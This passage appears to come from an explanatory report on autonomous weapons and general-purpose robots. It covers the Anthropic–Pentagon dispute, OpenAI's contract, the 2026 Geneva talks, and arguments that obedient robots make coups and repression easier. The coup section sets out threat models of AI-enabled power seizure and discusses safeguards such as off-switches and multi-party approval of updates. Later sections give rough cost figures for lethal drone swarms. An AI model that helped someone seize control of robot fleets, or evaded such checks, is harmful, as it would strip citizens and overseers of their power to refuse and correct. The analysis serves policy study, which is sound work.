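The appeals ruling should worry robot makers who want to enforce limits technically. The signatories of the 2022 letter promised to explore features that reduce the risk of weaponisation. Such features could include a lock that stops the robot from walking if it detects a gun's recoil, or a software update that disables a stolen machine. Anthropic had no comparable technical control and still lost. If the majority's reading stands and also applies to robots, a maker that could switch off an army's robots would look like a greater risk than one that only wrote a prohibition into the contract.

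### OpenAI's agreement and Kalinowski's resignation

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it dealt with them differently. The contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would keep its models in the cloud instead of installing them on weapons, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances.

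Anthropic's terms ruled out certain uses even if they were lawful, whereas OpenAI's clause on weapons mostly repeats limits that the Pentagon already had. OpenAI argued that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so relaxing them later would not loosen its terms. If so, the clause adds to those limits, though an outsider can't easily tell how a dispute over it would go. Amodei, who leads a direct competitor, called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. A few days later, after criticism from many others, OpenAI and the Pentagon added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

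Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI over the agreement on 7 March. Many headlines called Kalinowski the company's head of robotics, but OpenAI clarified that the job was to lead only robotics hardware. Kalinowski accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the safeguards, and that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. Kalinowski called this primarily a "governance concern".

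The agreement concerned AI models on classified networks, and Kalinowski did not claim otherwise, so the resignation is not a sign that OpenAI was about to arm robots. It is a better example of what a senior engineer can do when a company settles such a question in a weekend. It drew attention to the process, but the contract stayed in force.

Of these company measures, Anthropic's two limits are the only ones that a state customer openly ordered a supplier to drop. Anthropic kept them, but they stopped limiting the customer, which removed the product and bought another. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and few robotics start-ups could absorb a loss close to that size. OpenAI's terms survived because the Pentagon found them acceptable. Boston Dynamics has kept its pledge for four years, but no government has publicly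 ordered it to do otherwise.

A supplier probably has more bargaining power if nobody else can make its product. Even after the ban, American officials kept talking to Anthropic about its newer model, Mythos, because they wanted its skill at finding security flaws. A company that sells robot dogs has many competitors, and some of them are willing to arm their robots.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

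Permitting "any lawful use" leaves most of the limits to the law and the Pentagon's own rules. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. American diplomats have explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control. A commander who knows how an autonomous weapon behaves and decides to send it into a particular area for a particular hour may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon fires.

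The directive mostly adds procedure. Developers have to test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy who tries to confuse it, and show that it can stay within the time and area the commander intended or else stop and request instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Some kinds are exempt from this review, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

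The Pentagon can change these rules without Congress's approval. Congress has asked it to report any change to the directive, but has not written the requirement for human judgement into law. The January 2026 memo that ordered the "any lawful use" clause subtitled its section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". That wording does not change the directive, but it suggests that an official who wanted to loosen it might find support.

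The directive is still more useful than a company's pledge in one respect, because it applies to every weapon the Pentagon buys, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by changing suppliers. A robot maker worried that a less scrupulous rival will undercut it has good reason to prefer such rules.

### The 2026 conference in Geneva

An international treaty would go further, because no single state could loosen it. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's seventh review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was meant to decide what should follow the talks.

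Most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. According to the legal news service Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and argued that existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, though Jurist describes the same 98 of the convention's 128 members as supporting negotiations or being open to them.

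The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia, which had blocked the agenda on the first day, maintained that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the last night. It originally called for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and sounds somewhat exasperated, but Jurist's account of the outcome is much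 the same.

States agreed that a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will wait until the draft is finished to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

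Thöni has a point, since the experts now have a deadline for producing a text. But the consensus rule still applies, so any member can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Løvold expects supporters to look elsewhere. When earlier talks under the same convention stalled, other states negotiated separate bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. Those treaties made the weapons disreputable and led many countries to destroy their stocks, but they did not bind the armies most likely to build autonomous weapons in large numbers.

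Even a strong treaty would cover only weapons, and the Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. A ban on machines that choose whom to kill could stop an army from letting the gun tracker pick its own targets. But it would still allow a laboratory to publish a better way for robots to climb stairs, or a border force to buy the mountain rescuers' person-following system and use it without a gun.

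## The case that general-purpose robots make coups and repression easier

Some critics of general-purpose robots worry less about robots carrying weapons than about robots replacing soldiers, police officers and officials. These people can refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do by force. A ruler whose robots did their jobs could ignore their refusal. Pledges not to arm robots do little to prevent this, because much of the work of controlling a population does not involve shooting anyone.

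### From needing people to replacing them

A ruler needs other people to arrest thousands of protesters, guard the television station and keep the power stations running, and those people sometimes refuse. The political scientist Kara Kingma Neu (2018) recounts how part of the Philippine army changed sides in 1986 during mass protests against President Ferdinand Marcos, who then left the country. Workers can also refuse, by going on strike. Robots that could police the streets and run the power stations would remove both obstacles, so a smaller group could seize power or keep it.

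General-purpose robots could make coups and repression easier without anyone designing a weapon. A robot with dexterous enough hands could use the handcuffs, trucks and rifles that the police already own. Unarmed robots could carry protesters away or keep the electricity on during a general strike. The argument therefore applies even to a researcher who writes a walking controller and can reasonably say that they neither intended it for coercion nor designed it for that purpose.

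The argument applies less to machines that make soldiers more powerful without replacing them, because a tank's crew or a remotely controlled robot's operator can still refuse to take part. But partial automation reduces the number of people a ruler needs. If one operator can supervise 20 robots, and each robot replaces one police officer, a ruler who used to need 10,000 officers needs only 500 operators.

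A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters so much. Suppose a coup needs the support of *n* commanders, and each agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is

$P = p^n$

If commanders decide independently and each is as likely to agree as to refuse, a plot that needs ten of them has about a one in a thousand chance of recruiting them all, while a plot that needs three has a one in eight chance. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because plotters approach people they trust and commanders watch what their colleagues do, but three accomplices are still easier to find than ten.

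### How an army could come to obey one person

The most detailed version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and public administration, and that controls robots that can entirely replace soldiers and manual workers, which no current robots can do.

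More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson and his co-authors attribute this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their colleagues to be loyal too. A plotter would not have to persuade robots to take part. The plotter also would not need to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions while the plotters kept other units from intervening.

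Forethought describes how an army might end up with robots that would take part in a coup, even though it would be unlikely to buy them for that purpose. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces and can reasonably ask that military robots obey their orders. Developers might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Nobody may notice this omission until a head of state orders the robots to surround the legislature and gives a plausible legal reason.

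Armies are also used to machines that carry out orders without judging them, while human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Without those operators, either the robot must judge whether an order is legal or nobody will. Commanders may not want a robot that can refuse illegal orders, because it might also refuse a legal one in the middle of a battle.

Competition could leave little time to solve this problem. If a rival country is replacing its soldiers with faster machines, a general who asks for another year of tests has to justify the delay by pointing to a hypothetical coup. Forethought expects the pressure to be severe once AI speeds up weapons research. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI suppliers permit any lawful use, which suggests that governments already resist outside limits when they feel they are in a race, although that dispute was about software.

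Cheap robots would also spread for ordinary reasons, such as saving on wages. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18, running 10,000 robots around the clock for a year would cost nearly $1.6 billion. At $1, it would cost about $88 million, which almost any government could afford. But the $18 estimate is for machines that can't do a police officer's work, and robots that crowds regularly knocked over would presumably cost more.

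In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company uses advanced AI to build an industrial empire staffed by general-purpose civilian robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which then patrol the capital. The story requires the company to invent years' worth of technology in months, so it is more speculative than the one about a president and a badly specified chain of command. It still shows why a rule against building armed robots might come too late, since civilian factory robots can be switched to making weapons.

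After a coup, the new ruler could also replace striking workers with robots, and eventually the people who helped carry out the coup. Dictators often share power because they owe their position to supporters who might turn against them, and replacing those supporters would remove that reason.

### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people could lose influence over the state even if nobody plots to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states have treated people fairly well partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. That need gave governments reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments also had to avoid antagonising the groups that supplied their soldiers and police. If machines produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing, these reasons would weaken, even under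 elected leaders who obeyed the law.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this loss of influence to what happens in "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison is useful but doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

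The process might be pleasant for a long time. In what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment, crime and corruption may fall and public services may improve, while voting and protesting achieve less and less. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a nuisance to manage, and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

Much of this could happen without robots, through software that does office work. Robotics matters because electricians, lorry drivers and police officers would otherwise keep some bargaining power after accountants and civil servants had lost theirs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. But progress might be slower in robotics than in software, and if robots stayed clumsy, people who do physical work could remain hard to replace for many years.

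### Has refusal really restrained rulers?

This argument assumes that human refusal has made a real difference. Political scientists have mostly tested that by studying uprisings. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to topple a regime, end an occupation or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The researchers counted defections by security forces only when the forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale, not when soldiers deserted one by one. Such defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

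They estimate that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by 46. For a campaign with one chance of success for every four of failure, this would raise the probability of success from 20% to about 92%. The estimate is probably imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. Defections had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns.

The same two researchers later analyzed 80 nonviolent campaigns and found that major defections increased the likelihood of success by nearly 60%, according to *Interacting with Security Forces* (Nennstiel, 2025), a review of research on disobedience by soldiers and police. Both results suggest that refusal matters a great deal, but neither proves that it caused the success. Soldiers may abandon a ruler who is already losing. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) proposes that troops are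 strongly influenced by whether the regime looks fragile and whether they benefit from it. Stephan and Chenoweth say their data can't establish causation because they don't capture the order of events.

The data are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out movements that the authorities crushed before they grew large enough to record. If obedient soldiers crushed these movements, the data may understate how much refusal matters.

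Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large-scale defection. Nennstiel's examples include South Korea in 1987 and Nepal in 2006. Movements can therefore win without troops refusing orders, but a general who expects refusal may never give the order, which leaves researchers with no defection to count. Nennstiel cites several studies in which commanders became reluctant to pass on orders for a violent crackdown, even one they favoured, because their subordinates might balk, a concern they would not have with obedient robots.

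Refusal also takes quieter forms than changing sides. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) calls the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause defections "limited and mixed", partly because earlier studies lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. After separating them, it finds that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, public criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while soldiers more often deserted or switched sides during violent campaigns. A police officer can weaken a crackdown at little personal risk by arriving late and then standing around, which an obedient robot would not do.

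*Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) notes that harsh repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly, and so can widespread defection. What the security forces decide to do often determines the outcome, so it would matter greatly if they could no longer make that decision.

### Dictators who already have loyal forces

Robot soldiers would have no relatives among the protesters they faced. No army of robots has yet been used against protesters, so the closest comparison is with forces that rulers have chosen for their loyalty. Nennstiel reports that professionals are less likely than conscripts to refuse orders to repress a nonviolent movement. They have careers to protect and tend to have fewer friends outside the force. Refusal is also less likely when the security forces and protesters come from different ethnic groups. Foreign mercenaries are an extreme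 case, since protesters have few ties to them and little chance of winning them over. During the Arab Spring, the Egyptian army defected, but the army of Bahrain, which has long recruited abroad, did not.

Such loyalty may prevent protests. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that large nonviolent uprisings are less likely to start against a dictator whose security forces are personally loyal, and that those forces are more likely to repress the protests that do occur. If robots had a similar effect, much of the damage would be invisible, because people who expect to lose don't protest.

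These findings also support the objection that dictators already repress people with human help. Rulers can usually find enough volunteers and have learned how to keep them. Tófalvi (2013), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, describes autocrats buying loyalty with money and privileges, and recruiting in ways that keep soldiers distant from society. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022), found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, a decline that robots did not cause. Robots might change little in a country with a well-paid and carefully selected police force.

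But human loyalty is expensive and sometimes fails suddenly. Rulers seldom spread rewards evenly, so some units resent others. Rulers also take precautions against their own armies, such as setting up rival forces. Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that security forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had taken a broad set of these precautions. Dahl thinks this helps explain why regimes that look very stable can collapse within weeks of an uprising. A dictator with robots would not have to bribe anyone or play one unit off against another.

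Robots would probably make the most difference in countries where a would-be autocrat can't now find enough willing people. Soldiers who would refuse to close the legislature restrain an elected president in a way that they don't restrain an established dictator. Robots could therefore matter more in a democracy than in a state that is already very repressive.

### When the soldiers are the danger

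Soldiers do not always disobey for good reasons. The political scientist Jack Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) that an army can betray a dictator in two ways, by staging a coup or by refusing to put down an uprising. Sometimes it does both. Sudan's army joined the protesters against President Omar al-Bashir in 2019 and then took power (Neu 2021). Egypt's army helped remove one president in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor in 2013. A government with obedient robots would have less to fear from its generals, which would be a benefit if the government were democratic.

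Soldiers do not reliably refuse to commit atrocities. In November 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. Some soldiers also kill out of anger or fear without orders, and robots might do this less, as Arkin hopes. Replacing soldiers with robots could therefore reduce the crimes soldiers commit on their own initiative while making it easier for leaders to order crimes.

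Whether robots would reduce or increase abuses depends on the country. They might reduce the harm done by a government that answers to voters but has a badly disciplined army, but they would increase the harm done by a ruler who wants to kill opponents and doubts that conscripts will shoot. The harms also differ in scale, because an angry patrol can kill the people in front of it, but a ruler who needs nobody's help could repress a whole country for decades. Abusive orders therefore seem a greater worry than undisciplined soldiers, even though human soldiers can't be relied on to refuse such orders.

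International outrage can restrain a government, as can refusal to carry out its orders. A British film-maker recorded the Dili massacre, and the resulting outrage became a turning point in East Timor's struggle for independence. Robots would not prevent foreign governments from objecting, but they might make it easier to keep witnesses away.

### Building robots that refuse

Engineers could try to build robots that can refuse orders. A well-designed robot might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, since it would have no career or family to protect. Forethought proposes training military robots to obey the law and reject orders that break it. Independent groups would test the robots in a wide range of imagined situations before an army could use them.

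Even if robots are built to obey the law, the law may be unclear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each insist that the other is acting illegally, and the robot has to obey one of them. A ruler could also change the law before using the robots. In a dictatorship, a law-abiding robot would enforce the dictator's laws. Forethought's analysis of safeguards covers only democracies.

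A ruler also has to win over or frighten large numbers of soldiers to overcome their consciences, but a single software update could change the rules in every robot overnight. Robots' rules against unlawful orders are therefore only as strong as the controls on who can rewrite them.

That makes it important to keep several people in charge. Forethought suggests that no one person should direct enough military robots to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general would need their cooperation. Alternatively, an order to a large group could require several people's approval, and a court could have the power to veto it. Either arrangement raises *n* in the formula above, which restores the chance that someone will refuse. It works only if these people are independent, however. A president who can appoint all five signatories can choose loyal ones, and vetting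 five people for loyalty is much easier than vetting an army.

Dividing control of robots among separate organisations might help, but research on human forces is a poor guide to how much. According to Peace Science Digest, human forces are more likely to defect when a ruler has split them up to prevent coups, but less likely to when the government has divided them by specialism. Nennstiel attributes the first effect largely to jealousy between rival forces and the difficulty of monitoring them all. Robots don't feel jealousy, so any benefit would have to come from their human commanders.

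Forethought also wants armies to buy robots from several suppliers that use AI from different developers. A hacker who found a flaw in one model could then take over only part of the force, and no supplier could control all of it. Using several suppliers would not protect against a president who openly required every supplier to put presidential orders first.

More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving the human army to deal with any human insurrection. The rule is clear and fairly easy to test. It would preserve the old check on a ruler who wanted to shoot protesters, if a human army still existed. But it would not cover robots that arrest people or break strikes without firing.

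Forethought recommends building robots with an off-switch that doesn't depend on the robot's own judgement, but it is hard to decide who should hold it. The switch couldn't stop a president who controlled it, and if a court or a supplier holds it, the army may see it as a way for outsiders to disarm the country during a war. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a government might replace a supplier that held the switch. Forethought had hoped that contracts would be hard for a government to weaken, because it can't rewrite a supplier's terms alone, but the Pentagon changed suppliers instead.

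Most of these rules are for military robots, but Forethought adds that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended purpose. Similar safeguards should therefore apply to any group of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a force capable of a coup, and to any factory that could discreetly switch to making military machines. This is the opposite of Forge's approach, which gives great weight to the purpose of a design.

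For a civilian robot maker, this rule may be most useful when applied to software updates. A company that can remotely change the behaviour of every robot it has sold has a kind of command over them, even if they belong to thousands of different warehouses and hospitals. It could require several people to approve each update and let owners refuse updates. Neither measure would make the robots worse at their jobs, whereas most ways of making a walking robot less useful to a dictator would. Owners who refused updates would miss some security fixes, so the company would have to accept some risk of hacking.

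### Too few robots, and not good enough

Present-day robots could not carry out a coup. Current humanoids can't reliably restrain someone who fights back, and they belong to so many owners that no single person can order them all into the street. Their number is not the main obstacle. A few battalions, usually of several hundred soldiers each, add up to a few thousand soldiers, and manufacturers shipped more than ten times as many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026.

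Both limits could change without anyone intending to build a police force. Better hands and balance would make the robots more useful in a care home and better at holding a person down. Fleet software that lets one supervisor run a hundred warehouse robots would work in much the same way for a hundred robot guards. It is very uncertain how soon such robots could replace police officers. The short timelines in Forethought's report depend on AI that can speed up its own development and then that of robots.

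Small drones may matter sooner than general-purpose robots, because armies already use them in enormous numbers and they are good at following and killing people. They are much worse at making arrests, searching houses or keeping a power station running, so a ruler who relied on drones would still need many people for these tasks.

Today's robots are weak enough that it is fair to doubt a coup by machines is close. That also makes this a good time to decide who may command and update large fleets, while no government depends on them and no president has to give anything up.

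## What AI safety researchers have said about weapons and robots

In 2013, twelve years before Forethought's report on coups, a user of LessWrong warned that a tyrant with combat drones would not need willing soldiers. LessWrong was already a major forum for discussing the dangers of advanced AI, but few people there pursued the idea. In the following years, AI safety researchers argued at length about autonomous weapons but wrote very little about whether it is right to make robots in general more capable.

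### A warning about obedient drones

The user Epiphany had watched a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, who wanted a law against weapons that kill without a human decision because they would let a few people hold too much power. Epiphany added that drones, unlike soldiers, can't revolt, and that even someone like Hitler had to convince people first. Epiphany also argued that a tyrant might assemble a drone army faster than a human one, since human soldiers need salaries and take 18 years to grow up.

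The post, *Near-Term Risk: Killer Robots a Threat to Freedom and Democracy*, has 105 comments, according to LessWrong's *Robotics* index page. Some commenters agreed that obedience was a problem. Others answered that a tyrant would still need people to supply, repair and program the drones, or that drones at least wouldn't torture prisoners out of boredom.

One commenter doubted that the danger from drones was "AI risk", a term they reserved for machines smarter than people. On this view, the drones were dangerous because of the power people gave them, not because of their intelligence. Epiphany had looked for an organisation working on the political dangers of simpler machines and found none. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not cover them, and studied how to keep a superhuman AI from causing a disaster. Another commenter replied by quoting Epiphany's earlier suggestion that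 people with that mission would achieve more by spending all their time on it.

Earlier discussions focused on whether anyone could define or enforce a ban. When D_Alex (2012) shared a Human Rights Watch report on LessWrong in *The Case against Killer Robots (link)*, people asked in the top replies whether pit traps and landmines would count. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2009) describes telling an audience, about half of them uniformed officers, that a ban would be unenforceable because rival armies would not open their software to inspectors. He also argued that a rule against robots deciding to shoot would achieve little if a robot could still choose to enter a situation where shooting was the only rational choice. Goertzel hoped people would create a benevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can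 do most intellectual work at least as well as people, before smart battlefield robots became widespread.

### The Future of Life Institute's campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that includes Human Rights Watch, had been pressing for a ban since April 2013. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, took up the cause with an open letter in July 2015. The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), and Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. This letter prompted Arkin and Ackerman to defend further research on military robots.

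The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) acknowledges that robots might spare soldiers and might also make war easier to start, but it doesn't try to settle which effect is larger. The signatories' main concern is an arms race. They argue that once one major power builds autonomous weapons, others will follow, and the weapons will become cheap and common because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare materials. They expect the weapons to eventually reach terrorists and dictators who want tighter control of their people. They also fear that AI weapons would turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits.

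In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The proposed ban did not cover remotely piloted drones, and the letter did not mention unarmed robots. The researchers had therefore thought about coercive use from the start, but only where a weapon was involved.

The day after the announcement, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 2,981 such researchers among 20,171 signatories, or about 15%. The total number of signatories has since passed 34,000. These counts show strong support among people who build AI and robots, most of whom did not work on AI safety, a very small field in 2015.

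Russell's best-known argument is that a handful of people could launch a million weapons that find their own targets, whereas killing a million people with rifles takes an army, because each rifle needs someone to fire it. This is why he calls such weapons scalable weapons of mass destruction. They don't require an AI smarter than people. The Institute dramatised the argument in a 2017 film, *Slaughterbots*, in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill students and politicians with small explosive charges. Russell says at the end of the film that the technologies already exist and only need to be combined and made smaller.

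The Institute still wants a treaty, but the Geneva conference of November 2026 failed to produce a mandate to negotiate one. Løvold reports that the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

### Why people worried about AGI should care

Many people who feared a catastrophe from AGI did not see autonomous weapons as their problem. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Institute, tried to change their minds in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020.

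Aguirre's first argument is that controlling these weapons would be practice for controlling AGI. In both cases, rival states fear coming second, so they work in secret and neglect safety. Both technologies are dangerous at first because they work badly, and they remain dangerous once they work well. Aguirre thought a weapons treaty would be the easiest first agreement for military powers to reach, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race and few companies yet made money from the weapons it might ban.

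Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, which is a barrier to atrocities. Replacing them with weapons that can't refuse would remove that barrier, but the owner of a weapon that can refuse has to worry that it will also disobey legal orders. AI safety researchers face much the same problem with any powerful AI, because they want its operators to be able to correct it but don't want it to help just anyone who gains control of it.

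Aguirre also estimated the cost of Russell's scalable weapon, assuming that a small drone that hunts people costs $100, half the drones fail, and delivery doubles the cost. Each death would then cost $400, so $40 million would pay for 100,000 deaths, a toll comparable to that of a nuclear strike on a city. Aguirre thought the drones might fit into one shipping container. An attacker could also choose victims by ethnic group or uniform and leave buildings standing, which might make such weapons more tempting to use than a nuclear bomb.

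The third argument is about war between major powers. A commander wants to know what an autonomous weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict the weapon's behavior can exploit it. Armies would therefore have a reason to build weapons that behave unpredictably and react faster than people can intervene. If two such forces faced each other, they could start a war that nobody had chosen.

Because a nuclear war would kill so many people, even a slight increase in its probability could outweigh the soldiers' lives that robots save. If automation saves *S* soldiers and raises the probability of a nuclear war that kills *N* people by Δ*p*, it costs lives overall when

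$\Delta p \cdot N > S$

Aguirre puts *N* at between one and seven billion and *S* at tens of thousands at most. If *N* is one billion and *S* is 50,000, automation does more harm than good when it raises the probability by more than one in 20,000.

Lin-Greenberg's war games, however, suggest that losing machines instead of people can ease a crisis. If robots made nuclear war less likely by one chance in 20,000, the same calculation would count heavily in their favour. Aguirre's formula shows how much depends on escalation, but it can't show that the weapons are harmful, because nobody has measured Δ*p* well enough to know whether it is positive.

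### Doubts about the treaty

Some of the sharpest critics shared Aguirre's fear of AGI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, a commenter whom Aguirre addresses as Ben expected that a weapons treaty would not improve the military use of AI or the development of AGI. Ben thought it could also use up goodwill that governments and companies would need for later agreements. Ben argued that requiring a human in the loop might achieve nothing, because someone could sit in an office pressing "confirm" without understanding the machine's choices. Ben also gave at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from science or business, where treaties about warfare would be the wrong tool.

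Another commenter, whom Aguirre calls Oliver, believed that most regulation does more harm than good and that the Institute hadn't shown that its proposals were an exception. Oliver disliked the viral films and strong rhetoric. If AI safety researchers campaigned for a bad rule on weapons, governments might trust them less when they asked for rules on AGI.

Aguirre replied that the better comparison was arms-control agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which restrained armies and left the biotechnology industry healthy. Armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons in any case, and an international agreement gives them more policies to choose from. But Aguirre accepted that weapons treaties would be a less relevant precedent if AGI developed mainly in private companies.

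Companies have built the leading AI models, much as Ben thought they might, but governments have also been involved, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. If the Geneva talks were practice for governing AGI, they have gone badly so far, because they have mainly shown how easily one or two states can weaken an agreement that most others want.

### Bogosian's defence of autonomous weapons

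Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, rejected the campaign altogether in a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nothing Wrong with AI Weapons*. He disclosed that he had just begun a research proposal for the US Army, but said he had formed his opinions before then.

Bogosian answered the objection that only a person should decide to kill by arguing that armies don't work that way now. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a separate team checks the coordinates, and a gun crew carries it out. Nobody stops to consider whether each killing is moral. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander who set the procedures, and it could fall on an engineer in the same way.

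Bogosian also doubted that keeping soldiers out of danger would cause enough extra wars to cancel the benefit. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't remove the risk of extra wars, because remotely controlled robots also keep soldiers out of danger. He expected military projects to make AI safer, since few other machines have to meet such strict reliability requirements.

One commenter replied that cheap autonomous weapons would make killing easier for terrorists. Bogosian pointed out that a bullet already costs about 25 cents. The commenter answered that the main cost of shooting someone is the labour, which autonomy reduces. Russell makes the same argument, and Bogosian's comparison with bullets doesn't address it.

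In a later and much longer essay, Bogosian weighed the effects of autonomous weapons one by one and concluded that they are more likely to be good than bad. He wrote that the uncertainty was enough to justify neutrality, but not effort against them. He argued that anyone who still opposed them should work for a treaty rather than stir up general hostility, which mostly affects Western democracies. He cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and the threatened boycott of KAIST, and feared that such protests would leave Russia and China relatively stronger.

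Some of the reasoning is weak. For example, Bogosian argues that no army will adopt a weapon that can't distinguish its own soldiers from the enemy's, and that a weapon able to do this could also distinguish enemies from civilians. That might hold when both sides wear uniforms. But in a guerrilla war the enemy dresses like civilians, while friendly soldiers can carry radio beacons, so a weapon could be very good at sparing its own side and still kill civilians.

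Lastly, Bogosian concluded that people worried about AI weapons should shift their attention from accidents and moral dilemmas to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. Bogosian considered this question more important and more neglected. Soldiers or police had recently helped bring down governments in Armenia, Sudan and Bolivia, and obedient weapons might not have done so.

Bogosian thought some kinds of automation would instead leave a dictator with fewer people to call on, because the crew of an anti-aircraft gun can also guard a palace against a crowd, but an automatic gun can't. He argued that not every rebellion improves a country, that the perpetrators of the worst mass killings had rarely needed much persuading, and that machines wouldn't go beyond their orders to commit rape or take revenge. For the time being, he supported a rule that autonomous weapons must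 refuse to target their own country's people. Forethought later suggested the same rule.

A commenter who agreed with most of the essay thought it badly underestimated what authoritarian rulers could do with such weapons. Bogosian then accepted that liberal states were less likely to use the weapons for policing, so bad regimes would gain disproportionately from any added stability. This concession weakens the essay's overall verdict, which had treated greater stability as potentially good or bad. If stability mainly helps dictators, the weapons' benefits in war have to be large to make up for it.

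### The dispute over cheap drones

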